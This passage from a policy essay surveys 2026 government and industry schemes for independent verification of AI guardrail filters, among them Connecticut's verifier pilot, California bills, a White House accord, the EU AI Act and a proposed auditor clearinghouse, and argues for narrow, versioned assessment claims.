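Access to a vendor's files also doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but someone still has to make sure the results are useful. An assessor might learn less from a million log entries chosen by the vendor than from 1,000 the assessor picked at random. The New York bill would have the state specify how much access developers must give verifiers, while protecting trade secrets. Guardrail contracts could also specify access and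 protect trade secrets.

### What the schemes of 2026 cover

Governments and companies started several verification schemes in 2026, but most are designed for whole AI systems or the most capable models and apply to add-on tools only indirectly, if at all.

Connecticut has gone furthest among the American states. Its governor signed a broad AI law on May 14, according to the auditing firm BABL AI, and its provisions take effect between October 2026 and January 2028 (Mondaq, *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*). One part creates a pilot from July 2027 with up to five independent verifiers. As Fathom, which supported the law, describes it, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether a company meets them, and companies choose whether to take part. A guardrail vendor might be able to volunteer if the state accepts a filter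 as an AI product in its own right. The verifiers would then need outcomes written for filters, such as a maximum miss rate for a stated use.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. *CHAPTER 426* directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine a framework for verifying AI "models and applications" and to report by November 1, 2026. If the commission recommended a framework, it also had to consider whether the state could license the verifiers. The wording is broad enough to include guardrail tools, but the study places no duties on their vendors.

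In June, two California legislators announced that they were amending their bills on third-party assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together (MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026)). Both bills were still proposals then, so vendors should check their current status before planning around them. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers as still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

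Two other Californian bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, could matter more for guardrail tools. They would require independent audits of companion chatbots for child safety, and each had passed one house of the legislature by early August, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). An auditor would have good reason to ask how well a chatbot's filters work, even if another company had made them, and the deployer would then need evidence from that vendor.

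The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes parts of the text, in which the companies promise "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

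The accord's controls apply to frontier models, the most capable ones, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor might therefore examine a filter that Google runs around its own model, but a filter that Google releases for others seems to fall outside the accord's controls. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell two of the best-known add-on tools, are not among the signatories that Rugaber and colleagues name. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

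Britain has focused on the assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, identifies problems with the quality of assessments, assessors' skills, their access to information, and innovation. All four problems apply to guardrail tools, but the roadmap sets no evidence standard for them. The government's website now labels the roadmap a previous government's paper, so its future is uncertain.

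The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty on add-on vendors. A company that builds a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, specifying the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. A guardrail vendor could be one of these suppliers. However, the requirement exempts most suppliers of free, open-source tools, and an ordinary customer service chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. The vendor also only has to help its customer comply, which is different from proving that the filter works.

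### Who picks the assessor?

A company that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to prevent this. The clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditing firms and support them with fees from companies that opt in. It would also assign auditors to companies, so an auditor would not have to please a client to get the next job.

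There is some good evidence for this approach from outside AI. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, economists took a randomly chosen group of polluting factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories they audited later polluted less. The economists made all these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the assignment alone achieved, and a clearinghouse would be wise to copy the rechecks too.

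The weak point is that participation is voluntary, so a vendor that expects a bad result can stay out, and buyers may not know that the better vendors joined. Large deployers could fix much of this by refusing to buy any tier IV tool that hasn't been through the process. Another concern, which Desai raises, is that expensive assessments would shut out smaller companies. The Federation of American Scientists has AI models in mind, but repeating a guardrail test is likely to cost much less than examining a frontier model, so fees for vendors could be lower.

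Assigning auditors neutrally would not help if they examined the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. These warnings suggest that assessors should test a guardrail tool as the deployer will use it, including against attackers if the vendor claims the tool stops them, and count harmful false alarms as well as misses. They also suggest that a certificate should not excuse the vendor from responsibility when the tool fails.

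The organisation cites a 2021 New York City law as an example of failure. The law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide whether their own tools qualify. The guardrail tiers have the same weakness, because a deployer could avoid an outside assessment by saying that its filter only advises a reviewer. To test that claim, someone would have to check how often reviewers disagree with the filter.

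A companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. These are good reasons not to let even an accredited assessor certify a guardrail tool as "safe". An assessor can, however, confirm that Sluice 2.3 caught 372 of 400 planted instructions, or repeat the test and report a different number. The certificate should name the claim the assessor checked, the version, the settings and the date.
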